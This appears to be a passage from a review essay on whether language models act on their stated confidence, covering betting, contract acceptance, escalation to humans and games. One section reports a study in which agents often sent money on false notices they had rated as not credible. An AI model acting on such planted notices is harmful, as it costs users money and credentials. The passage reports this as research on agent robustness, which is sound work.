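Models see the market price in the betting prompt but not in the prompts that ask for their beliefs. A model may therefore state a probability of 55%, learn that the crowd's estimate is 40%, and reasonably lower its own before it bets. Its bet would then match the lower estimate, which nobody recorded.

Models would often forecast better by deferring to market prices. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' forecasts with prices on Manifold, another prediction market, on the date each model's training data ended. Every model was less accurate than the price, with a mean squared error 1.61 to 2.64 times as large. When *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) included market data in the prompt, most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a study of bets on which words would come up in company earnings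 calls, models gave better-calibrated forecasts when they treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate.

However, moving part of the way towards the price changes the size of the best bet and leaves its direction alone. If a model gives the price a weight *w* and keeps a weight of 1 − *w* on its own estimate, its new belief *p*′ satisfies

$$p' - q = (1-w)(p-q)$$

Lowering *w* below 1 doesn't change the sign of the difference, but it shrinks the Kelly stake in proportion to *w*. The table shows this for the earlier example of a model that stated 55% and has $100 to bet at a price of 40 cents.

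| Belief when betting | Best bet for log wealth | Distance from the $25 bet on Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, as stated | $25.00 on Yes | $0 |
| 50%, the coin-flip baseline | $16.67 on Yes | $8.33 |
| 45%, two thirds of the way to the price | $8.33 on Yes | $16.67 |
| 40%, the same as the price | no bet | $25.00 |
| 30%, beyond the price | $25.00 on No | $50.00 |

A model that defers to the market, partly or completely, is never further from its stated belief than the baseline that doesn't bet. To do worse than that baseline on a question, a model has to bet against its stated belief or stake more than twice the amount that belief implies. Most models did worse on average, so deference alone can't explain the results.

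Complete deference to the price could explain some of the mismatches in direction. If a model adopts the price as its own belief, neither side of the bet is better, but the prompt still requires a concrete bet. The model's choice of side would then be arbitrary and would match its earlier forecast about half the time. This would not explain why the GPT models' match rates were below half.

The prompt is also evidence against complete deference to the market, because it calls the market "inefficient" and tells the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the price. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Pal and colleagues say they told models the market was fair and free of arbitrage. They may have meant only that the payouts matched the listed probabilities, which the prompt does say.

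But the instruction to form an estimate creates another difficulty, because the model never sees its earlier forecast and has to make a new one, which may fall on the other side of the price. This can happen by chance when the earlier forecast is close to the price, and a mismatch counts the same in the match rate whether the gap between them is one point or forty. Chance is unlikely to be the main cause, though. Each model's choices of side under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%, so a model that bet against its forecast under one goal usually did so under the other.

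A steady difference between the two estimates would fit this pattern. The model had to answer with a single letter for logit confidence, while the betting prompt allowed it to reason. Seeing a price can also shift a model's estimate past that price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that models given market data and other sources tend to be cautious about outcomes priced as almost certain. A model that estimates 97% when it sees no price, and 90% when it sees a price of 95 cents, would be right to bet on No.

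The example in the prompt may matter as well. The printed Metaculus prompt works through a single case, in which the model's estimate is ten points above the price and the right bet is $18.30 on Yes. If that example nudged models towards Yes, a model whose forecasts were below the price on 70% of questions could match them only 30% of the time, and it would choose the same side under both goals. The coin-toss prompt gave an example for each side, so the check would not have caught this. (Its example for No also had the wrong stake, $13.30 where the Kelly rule gives $40, but the side was right.)

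Pal and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that a forecast from one conversation poorly predicts how these models bet in another, but weaker evidence that a model bets against the belief it holds when it bets. Asking for the forecast with the price shown, or showing the model its earlier forecast before it bets, would distinguish between these two possibilities.

### When stated probabilities contradict one another

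A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other, so that no set of bets fits them all. Suppose it gives an event a 55% chance of happening and, in another conversation, a 65% chance of not happening. If a Yes bet costs 40 cents, a No bet costs 60 cents, and the winning bet pays $1, both bets look profitable by the model's probabilities, but buying one of each costs $1 and always returns $1.

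Someone who could trade with the model at its stated probabilities would sell it both contracts for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a forecaster is open to a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to measure how badly each of 15 models' own forecasts contradict one another. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Four basic ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation either side, combine into 14 events. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

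The measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either of the two, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who spread a dollar's worth of contracts equally over the three events would make about 1.1 cents whatever happened. The measure is also the most that any one stated probability would have to change to make the whole set consistent, so a score of 0.01 means that the set can be made consistent without changing any probability by more than one percentage point.

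The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities by about 0.2 percentage points would usually remove the contradictions, and changes that small would not affect most bets. Some of Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities would have to change by about 20 points, so a bet that fits one of its stated probabilities may well contradict another. A researcher who compares the bet with only one of them could wrongly conclude that the model failed to act on its forecast, when the problem was that its forecasts were inconsistent.

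For GPT-OSS-120B, the contradictions depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. When they asked about all 14 events in one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. When they used separate queries, adding an irrelevant note, such as a remark that the person asking had a gut feeling of around 70%, could make the profit about ten times larger. The model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the contradictions. A model may give consistent probabilities when it sees related questions together but contradict itself when they arrive separately, as they would from different users.

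### Stake size as a sign of confidence

If models stake more when they are more confident, their bigger bets should win more often. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested this with a fictional currency, LLMCoin. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each answer would be right. In the betting condition, each predictor started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. The questions came in four rounds of 25. Predictors saw their results after each round and could not stake more in a round than they held. Each predictor played three times.

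| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may come from the order of the rounds. In the first round, models had a million coins to spread over 150 bets, so they could stake at most 6,667 on average. By the start of the last round, the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million, so stakes could be more than four times as large. Meanwhile, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% as the models learned which answerers were weak. Early bets were therefore smaller and less accurate for reasons that need not involve confidence in particular predictions.

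The order of the rounds can't explain the 98.8% in the last row, because no model got more than 89.3% right in any round. So at least the largest stakes went to predictions that were safer than the rest. The 89.1% in the row above is much weaker evidence that larger stakes went to safer predictions, because it is close to the average for the last round.

The three models also bet differently. Qwen came closest to the Kelly rule. It staked large amounts on easy questions for strong answerers and tiny amounts where it was unsure, although in one run it staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round. Grok and Mistral were more erratic, and some of their stakes didn't fit the difficulty of the question. In two Mistral runs and one Grok run, the total stakes in a round exceeded the bankroll by about 0.2%. The excess was trivial, but Todasco concludes that software outside the model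 should enforce such limits.

Todasco didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the study can't show whether stakes match stated confidence. It does show that stake size partly distinguishes correct predictions from incorrect ones. A model trying only to end with as many coins as possible, as the prompt instructed, would have put the maximum on its ten or so safest predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the others. The models spread their stakes more evenly, which suggests some risk aversion and makes it harder to convert a stake into a probability.

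*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models size bets over a much longer run. It gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a bankroll and years of football data, and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. The agents wrote their own forecasting software, so the probabilities came from that software and were not stated confidence in the usual sense. All five models lost money on average, from 7.9% of the bankroll for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'.

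Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many then sized their bets another way. In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent had no principled method for sizing bets, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never ran it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to compute a quarter of the Kelly stake, repeatedly failed to format the calls that would have used it, and ended one run by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match. A one-off bet, like those in Pal and colleagues' experiment, would not expose these failures to carry out a plan.

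The stronger agents were more disciplined. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently staked a fraction of the Kelly amount. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season, which was sensible given that the rules required at least one bet every matchday. But Opus 4.6 also bet on its software's forecast for a Burnley match despite judging the forecast implausible given the squad. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban them from betting if they didn't, so the agent had a reason to act on a probability it did not believe.

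## Do agents take on, continue and hand over tasks as their stated chances imply?

An agent deciding whether to accept a job has to forecast its own success, and it has no market price to guide the forecast. Barkan and colleagues studied such decisions in three experiments, which covered short programming tasks, a series of paid contracts, and long software repairs.

The first experiment measured only confidence. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and estimated their chance of solving each in one attempt. The prompt warned that a failure after a positive prediction would be a very costly mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except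 in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable and discrimination seemed to improve. Even so, most Claude models discriminated less well (had a lower AUROC) than several Llama and GPT models.

An overconfident agent that acts on its estimates will take on too much work. The second experiment tested whether models do act on them.

### Nine contracts in a row

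Barkan and colleagues cast each model as a software contractor and offered it nine contracts, one after another. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that earned the model $1 if its code was correct and cost it $1 if not. The model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined with a yes or no, all in one short reply with no room to reason in between. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The full history stayed in the conversation, including a running total of profits.

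The researchers gave every model exactly a 50% chance of success. They took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and built 512 sequences of nine tasks, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They adjusted the tasks for two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting tasks this way left out the 676 that only some models could solve, so the choices were probably easier than those a real contractor would face.

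A model that accepts every contract, or declines every one, expects to earn nothing. If it accepts a share *s* of the contracts it can complete and a share *f* of those it can't, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{s+f}{2}, \qquad \text{profit per contract} = \frac{s-f}{2}$$

A model that judged its own ability perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts 95% of them can earn an average of at most 5 cents, however well its confidence separates the tasks it can do from those it can't.

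Barkan and colleagues use GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to show how differently models responded to failure.

| From the first contract to the ninth | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | almost no change, far too high | fell somewhat, stayed above 50% |
| Share of contracts accepted | almost no change | fell sharply, to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Profit per contract | stayed near zero | rose |
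| Discrimination (AUROC) | improved slightly | did not improve |

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. Requiring higher confidence before accepting a contract is enough to produce this result. Suppose a model accepts all the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, earning 5 cents per contract. If it raises its confidence cut-off and accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract. The same confidence estimates can produce both pairs of acceptance rates if only the cut-off changes.

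The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. More capable models were not reliably better at learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model remained overconfident, still predicting success more than half the time after failing at about half of what it attempted.

### Is it rational to decline at 70%?

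Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. They count a model as rational if it accepts contracts above some confidence threshold and declines those below it, and if its thresholds are consistent with maximising some *utility function*, a curve giving the value the model places on each level of wealth.

For the first condition, they grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had when the contract arrived, from −$8 to $8. For each amount, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

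That result is stronger evidence for some models than for others. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, predicting that it always accepts is right 95% of the time. Sonnet 3.5 is a better test because its later choices were split about evenly. The researchers also fitted each threshold to the same decisions they scored it on, and averaged the scores across wealth levels, some of which had very little data. For example, only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable tasks, so a model can be offered at most two contracts when it has $8.

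For the second condition, they used the fact that an agent exactly at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars and *p* is the threshold at that wealth, then

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The left side is the value of gaining a dollar divided by the value of keeping the one before it. If the threshold is 75%, the ratio is one third, so losing a dollar hurts three times as much as gaining one helps. At a stated confidence of 70%, accepting is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. A model that turns down work it expects to complete therefore counts as consistent. However, any thresholds between 0 and 1 would yield some increasing utility function, so the second condition is impossible to fail.

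A risk-neutral agent's threshold is 50% at every level of wealth. Accepting at a stated 70% has an expected profit of 0.7 − 0.3 = 40 cents, so a model that declines has a regret of 40 cents. Sonnet 3.5's averages alone don't show that it made such choices. If it stated 95% on half the contracts and 40% on the rest, its average would be 67.5%, and it would be right to decline half of them. But Barkan and colleagues found positive risk aversion in every model at every level of wealth, which by the equation above means that every fitted threshold was above 50%. The models therefore tended to decline contracts with stated chances between 50% and the threshold, which a risk-neutral agent would have taken.

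This is the reverse of the mismatch in RiskEval, where models answered questions even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Here the mismatch helped the models, because their confidence was inflated and a 50% cut-off would have led them to accept many contracts they would have failed.

The models may not be averse to risk. If a 75% threshold held at every level of wealth, the eighth dollar earned would be worth 1/2,187 of the first, which would be very strange for a contractor whose stated goal is to maximise profit. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which included instructions to decline any contract on which the models were not confident, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and be more careful. A model that followed those instructions would set a high cut-off whatever its attitude to risk.

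A model might also have learned to discount its own numbers. If the contracts it rates at 75% succeed only half the time, and it has noticed this, it should use 75% as its cut-off even if it is risk-neutral. But for most models the fitted risk aversion was lower once losses passed $2. They required less confidence after a bad run, when they had the most reason to distrust their estimates, which counts against this explanation. Barkan and colleagues see a weak resemblance to human behaviour under prospect theory, in which people who are losing become more willing to gamble.

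An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* attributes the gains of the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to increased risk aversion, which would mean that the confidence they required to accept a contract rose with experience. In the full paper, the models are instead risk averse from the start, and a modest drop in confidence leads them to refuse many contracts even if the threshold stayed the same. If most of a model's estimates are near 80% and its threshold is 75%, losing ten points of confidence would turn most acceptances into refusals. Fitting a separate threshold for each contract number would help decide between these explanations, but the published analysis groups decisions by wealth.

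The experiment is still good evidence that a stated probability can predict which jobs a model will accept. Barkan and colleagues also take it as support for the view that models report their confidence reliably. But the probabilities could predict choices well just by ranking the jobs in the right order, even if they were much too high or too low. The model also chose just after writing its probability, which made the two more likely to agree. And since every contract had the same stakes, these data can't show whether the model's cut-off for accepting a job would move if failure cost $10. A model with a fixed cut-off could look rational here and insensitive to stakes in RiskEval.

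### Confidence during a long task

An agent that struggles partway through a task it has accepted can continue, give up or ask for help. It can choose well only if it updates its estimated chance of success as the work proceeds.

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment is the software-repair test mentioned earlier, which used five OpenAI models and five Claude models. The 499 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. Each task allowed up to 70 tool calls. The models re-estimated their chances of success after every call and once more after submitting their work.

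The experiment measured the models' confidence but did not let them quit. They could finish only by submitting their work or using up the calls. The prompt asked them to try their best, but said that the accuracy of their estimates mattered, not their success on the task. The results therefore show what information an agent would have if it could quit, but not whether it would use that information.

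The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first made successes and failures easier to tell apart. But it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. By the later steps, their AUROC had dropped below its starting value and their overconfidence had grown. The researchers carried each model's last estimate forward after it submitted, so the change did not come from easy tasks finishing early and dropping out of the average.

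A company that wanted to use stated confidence to stop failing Sonnet agents would thus have done best to check it fairly early in the work. Several Sonnet models also distinguished successes from failures much better when they reflected on the finished code, so a check just before release might also have helped. OpenAI's models mostly improved as they worked, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

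Models that reason at length did no better than the rest, which surprised the researchers. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and more recent agents may keep better track of their progress.

### When handing over is worth the cost

An agent that doubts it will succeed often has a better option than giving up, which is to pass the decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the simplest version of the calculation. Handing over costs a fixed amount of human labour, *h*, and a wrong action by the agent costs a larger amount, *L*. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. It should hand over when this is more than *h*, which happens when

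$$p < 1 - \frac{h}{L}$$

Suppose an agent handles customer refunds. A wrong refund costs $200 and a human check costs $20, so the handover threshold is 1 − 20/200, or 90%. An agent that puts its chances of being right at 85% should ask for the check, because its expected loss from acting alone is 0.15 × $200 = $30, which is $10 more than the check costs.

The formula assumes that the human is always right and that waiting is free. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns a junior AI agent that can pass work to a more reliable senior one, allows for mistakes by the senior agent and for the cost of the steps that the junior has yet to take. Write *q* for the chance that the helper is right, *g* for the full price of handing over, *n* for the number of steps left and *k* for the cost of each. Handing over now costs *g* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and finishing alone costs *nk* + (1 − *p*)*L*.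 The agent should hand over when

$$p < q - \frac{g}{L} + \frac{nk}{L}$$

In the refund case, suppose the human is right 97% of the time and making the customer wait costs another $10, so *g* is $30. An agent that has finished its checks and only has to press the button now has a threshold of 97% − 15% = 82%. If it has ten steps left at $1 each, the threshold rises to 87%.

| Costs included | Agent finishes alone at 85% | Agent hands over | Threshold | Better choice at 85% |
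|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors, human labour | $30 | $20 | 90% | hand over |
| Also delay and human errors | $30 | $36 | 82% | finish |
| Also ten remaining steps | $40 | $36 | 87% | hand over |

The same stated confidence can therefore justify either acting or handing over to a human. Whether an agent is reckless to act at 85% depends on how harmful a delay would be and how often the human gets it wrong.

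Money already spent has no place in the formula, and the threshold falls as the remaining work shrinks. An agent near the end of a task has good reason to ask for help less often than it did at the start. If its confidence is also drifting upwards on tasks that it will fail, as the Claude Sonnet models' did, it is least likely to ask at the point where its estimate is most inflated. (The rule leaves out one option, which is to work a little longer and then decide. When the next few steps are likely to be informative, waiting can be better than either choice in the table.)

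*Act or Escalate?* tests whether a real agent has the right threshold by varying the agent's accuracy and finding the level at which it hands over half the time. If an error costs ten times as much as human labour, that level should be 90%. This is a sound test of whether the agent serves its employer well, but a less direct test of whether it follows its stated confidence. An agent that states 90% when its real chance of being right is 80%, and hands over when its stated figure falls below 90%, would hand over half the time at an accuracy of 80%, and so fail the test even though its choices fit its stated confidence.

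In some systems, software rather than the language model decides whether to hand a task to a human. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, a language model labels a post, and a separately trained model estimates whether the label is right, using the language model's stated confidence as one of its inputs. Software then compares the cost of letting an error through with the cost of a human reviewer's time to decide whether to keep the label or send the post to the reviewer.

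### Asking when it costs too much, or not asking when it is free

Models can err by asking for too much help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask even when this is certain to lower their score. If only the score matters, no stated confidence can justify asking, because it would be the worse choice even for a model with no chance of being right. Asking could make sense if a model gives more weight to answering correctly than to its score.

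In the 2026 version of their betting paper, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal and colleagues added an experiment that comes close to the opposite case, in which help is free and always right. They gave the same seven models 400 trivia questions and measured their stated and logit confidence in their answers. In a separate conversation, the models saw each question again and could call a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told models to use it only if they were unsure.

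Because the search is free and perfect, a model has reason to search whenever its confidence is below 100%. But the model is told to search only when unsure, and it may reasonably decide that 80% is sure enough. Pal and colleagues therefore set no correct threshold and tested only whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between each group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A correlation of 1 means that searches became rarer with each step up in confidence.

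Most scores were positive but well below 1. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's logit confidence, so low confidence there barely predicted when the model would search. Pal and colleagues also report that models often failed to search when their confidence in an answer was near zero.

The middling scores are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem, because a sharp cut-off lowers this measure. Suppose a model always searches on the tenth of the questions it is least confident about, and never on the others. Its behaviour follows its confidence perfectly, but nine of the ten groups have the same search rate, and with the usual treatment of ties the correlation is only 0.52. A model that always searches on the less confident half, and never on the rest, scores 0.87. Trivia questions are fairly easy for strong models, which may seldom have needed to search,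 so a score around 0.5 could come from a consistent model. The scores near zero are harder to explain this way, though a model that hardly ever searched could produce one by chance.

### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

An agent should also be less willing to act on outside information it doubts. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices that called for a payment, a password or a change of plans. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, it then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice.

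Even when the models had rated a notice 3 or lower for credibility, they often carried out the harmful action of sending the money. Gemini-3.6-Flash did so for 27% of the notices it distrusted and Qwen3-14B for 99%, with the other three models between 63% and 73%. These rates may be too low, since asking for a rating first made most of the models more cautious. Four of the five models were still more likely to act on notices they found more credible. But a credibility score of 2 is not a probability, and the prompt attached no costs to acting or refusing, so we can't tell from the experiment how far each model was from a sensible threshold.

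## In games, do models act on what they say they believe?

Games add an opponent, who usually knows something the model doesn't, such as the card in their own hand. Games also leave a full record, so a researcher can later compare the model's stated belief with both the truth and the move it made.

A belief about the hidden state of a game is different from a belief about winning. Suppose two players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, and the higher card takes the pot. A model holding a 15 may believe there is a 70% chance that its opponent's hidden card is lower, which implies a 70% chance of winning if neither player folds. Players of Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, also need beliefs about who the werewolves are, but in a debate or a simulated international crisis, the belief that usually matters is about each side's chance of winning.

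To choose a move, the model also needs to know the stakes. If its opponent bets, the model can fold (give up the pot) or call (match the bet). Poker players compare their chance of winning with the *pot odds*, which *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a set of tests that includes poker, defines as

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{current pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

The same decision threshold applies here, with the cost of calling as the loss and the current pot as the gain. If it costs 10 chips to call and the pot holds 50, calling gains chips on average when the chance of winning is above 10/60, or about 17%. A model that folds with a 70% chance of winning may have misjudged its opponent's card, or it may have judged the card well and not acted on that judgment.

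### From observation to belief to action

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested these two failures separately in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) using three games. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chose action A or B against an opponent with a fixed but unknown tendency to play each. The others were a three-player poker game with a 20-card deck, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues and try to spot the one player who doesn't know the secret word.

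The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly, for example, how likely the opponent was to play each action. They also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the truth from the language model's internal activations just before it chose a move. They call the probe's output the model's "internal belief".

Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used an untrained readout instead of a probe. Both kinds of belief were less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences, and both responded less well to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10 of the simplest game, the correlation between changes in the internal belief and the changes that probability theory requires had fallen to less than half its starting value.

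Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models act on their beliefs about an opponent's tendencies. For each belief, they worked out which action had the higher expected payoff and compared that payoff with what the model's own play would earn. Llama's play got only 34.4% of the way from random to perfect play, which is equivalent to picking the better of two actions about 67% of the time, with games weighted by how much was at stake. Acting on its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models also underused the beliefs they stated.

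The paper reports that acting on the internal belief would raise the payoff in about 95% of games, but this figure mostly measures how often the belief points to the better action. The researchers compared the best action with the model's full set of action probabilities, and any probability on the worse action lowers the expected payoff. A model that chose correctly 99% of the time would still count as having something to gain. The payoff shortfall is better evidence, and it remained when the researchers scored only each model's most probable action.

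Part of that shortfall comes from failing to compare payoffs rather than from ignoring beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, so in half of the games one action earns more whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so choosing A is a mistake whatever the model believes about the opponent. The payoff analysis pools these games with those in which the better action depends on the opponent's choice.

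Llama also favoured the letter A. When A was the better action, it often gave A a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. The bias followed the letter even when the prompt listed B first. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found a position bias in newer models that reason before answering. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash played matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They chose whichever option came first 61% to 67% of the time.

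#### Does the probe find the belief that matters?

Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the models' beliefs by adding the probe's direction to their activations. In about 70% of trials of the simplest game, this moved the models' choices towards those they made when the new belief was true (chance is 50%). For gpt-oss in the poker game, the result was close to chance.

The effect may be weak because the probe picks up only part of a richer representation that governs the model's choices. Pushing on that part would then do little even if the model acted faithfully on the whole. The researchers reply that this would be one way for the link between belief and action to break, because an accurate estimate is present when the model chooses, in a form that every later part of the network can easily read, and the choice doesn't make full use of it. They add that their payoff comparison doesn't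 depend on the probe having found the right representation, because it doesn't interfere with the model, and that the same shortfall appears with stated beliefs, which need no probe.

The reply shows that the models waste information. It doesn't show that a model believes one thing and does another in the ordinary sense, because the researchers define an internal belief as whatever a probe can best extract. In the simplest game, estimating the opponent's tendencies amounts to counting past moves, and a similar predictor given only the visible history did almost as well as the probe. The shortfall with stated beliefs is more relevant to whether models act on what they say, though the models stated those beliefs in response to a separate prompt.

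#### Stronger models and other games

The prompt for the simplest game allowed only a single letter in reply, so the models could not work out expected payoffs in writing. More capable models had less trouble. GPT-5.4 mini, also without written reasoning, nearly closed the payoff gap in games with two actions, where acting on its stated belief would have improved its expected payoff in 8.5% of games. With three actions, that figure rose to 28.1%. The letter bias mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, but the researchers don't report the payoff comparison for them.

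For a strong model, forming a correct belief may be harder than acting on it. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of the decisions examined when it relied on its own view of the opponent, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied a correct one. With older models, Sobotka and colleagues found that putting a model's internal belief into its prompt changed what it did but didn't reliably raise its payoffs.

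*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared models' stated beliefs with their actions in five games, including small versions of poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. A random move fits a stated belief half the time in the simplest poker game but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, so the study subtracts this chance rate. In the settings where a model's actions depended on the state of the game, a Qwen model's moves fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and a Mistral model's 17 points more often. An OLMo model's moves fitted its beliefs 4 points less often than chance. The belief prompt included an instruction to assume an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the action prompt included no description of the opponent, so some of the mismatches may reflect different assumptions.

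### Hunting for a hidden royal piece

A game can also show a model acting on a belief that is badly wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, designed a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, called the Regent. The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly make any other piece the Regent, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On each turn, the model replied with both its move and a list of squares where the opposing Regent might be, with a probability for each. Its opponent was a fixed chess program.

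The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google. Over 80 games, it captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, and only one of them was. It was right in none of 22 such captures in the first batch of games and one of 40 in the second. A well-calibrated model would have been right at least 31 times overall.

The model's beliefs were miscalibrated when it acted, but these 62 moves, if anything, fit those beliefs very well. Capturing the Regent wins immediately, so a player who thinks a piece is more likely than not to be the Regent should normally take it. An agent with such miscalibrated beliefs would be dangerous because it acted on them.

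Captured pieces are also an unusual sample because, as Joshi points out, a piece open to capture is less likely than others to be the Regent. He compared the model's probabilities with an even spread over all the opponent's remaining pieces. On captured squares, the even spread had a mean squared error of 0.0203, compared with 0.1445 for the model, and nearly all of the difference came from the high-confidence captures. The even spread's error suggests that about one captured piece in fifty was the Regent. The model's rate of one in 62 was no better, so its high confidence seems to have carried no information about which captures would win.

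Selection can't be the whole explanation, because across all turns after the Regent could first change, the model's probabilities were still worse than an even spread, though by much less. The Regent may have been impossible to find, since even a tracking program with access to the game's internal state didn't reliably beat that spread. But a model that can't find the Regent should report low confidence.

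Joshi tested other models on far fewer captures.

| Model | Correct, of captures at 50% or more | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

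Flash-Lite did clearly worse than the larger Gemini models, but the intervals for the other four rows overlap too much to rank them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is compatible with good calibration. Flash-Lite is also an extreme case, ranked the worst calibrated of 15 models on a separate benchmark that Joshi cites.

Joshi's evidence on whether moves followed beliefs comes from a different set of 91 captures. The model had listed the captured square as a possible hiding place in 24 of them (26.4%), close to the 29.2% expected by chance, so its suspicions had no detectable influence on which pieces it took. This result needs checking, because Joshi describes the 91 as captures where the model named at least two squares, but later says it named only one in 17 of the 24. Taking an unsuspected piece isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a free queen is worth having whether or not it is royal. A better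 test, which Joshi doesn't report, would count the turns on which the model gave a piece it could capture more than a 50% chance of being royal but didn't take it.

### Folding, calling and raising

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) is the most detailed recent poker study of this question. Copies of the same model played Texas Hold'em against one another at a four-player table. Before each action, the model wrote down its *equity* (roughly its chance of winning the pot), the pot odds, a rule supplied by the prompt, and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call.

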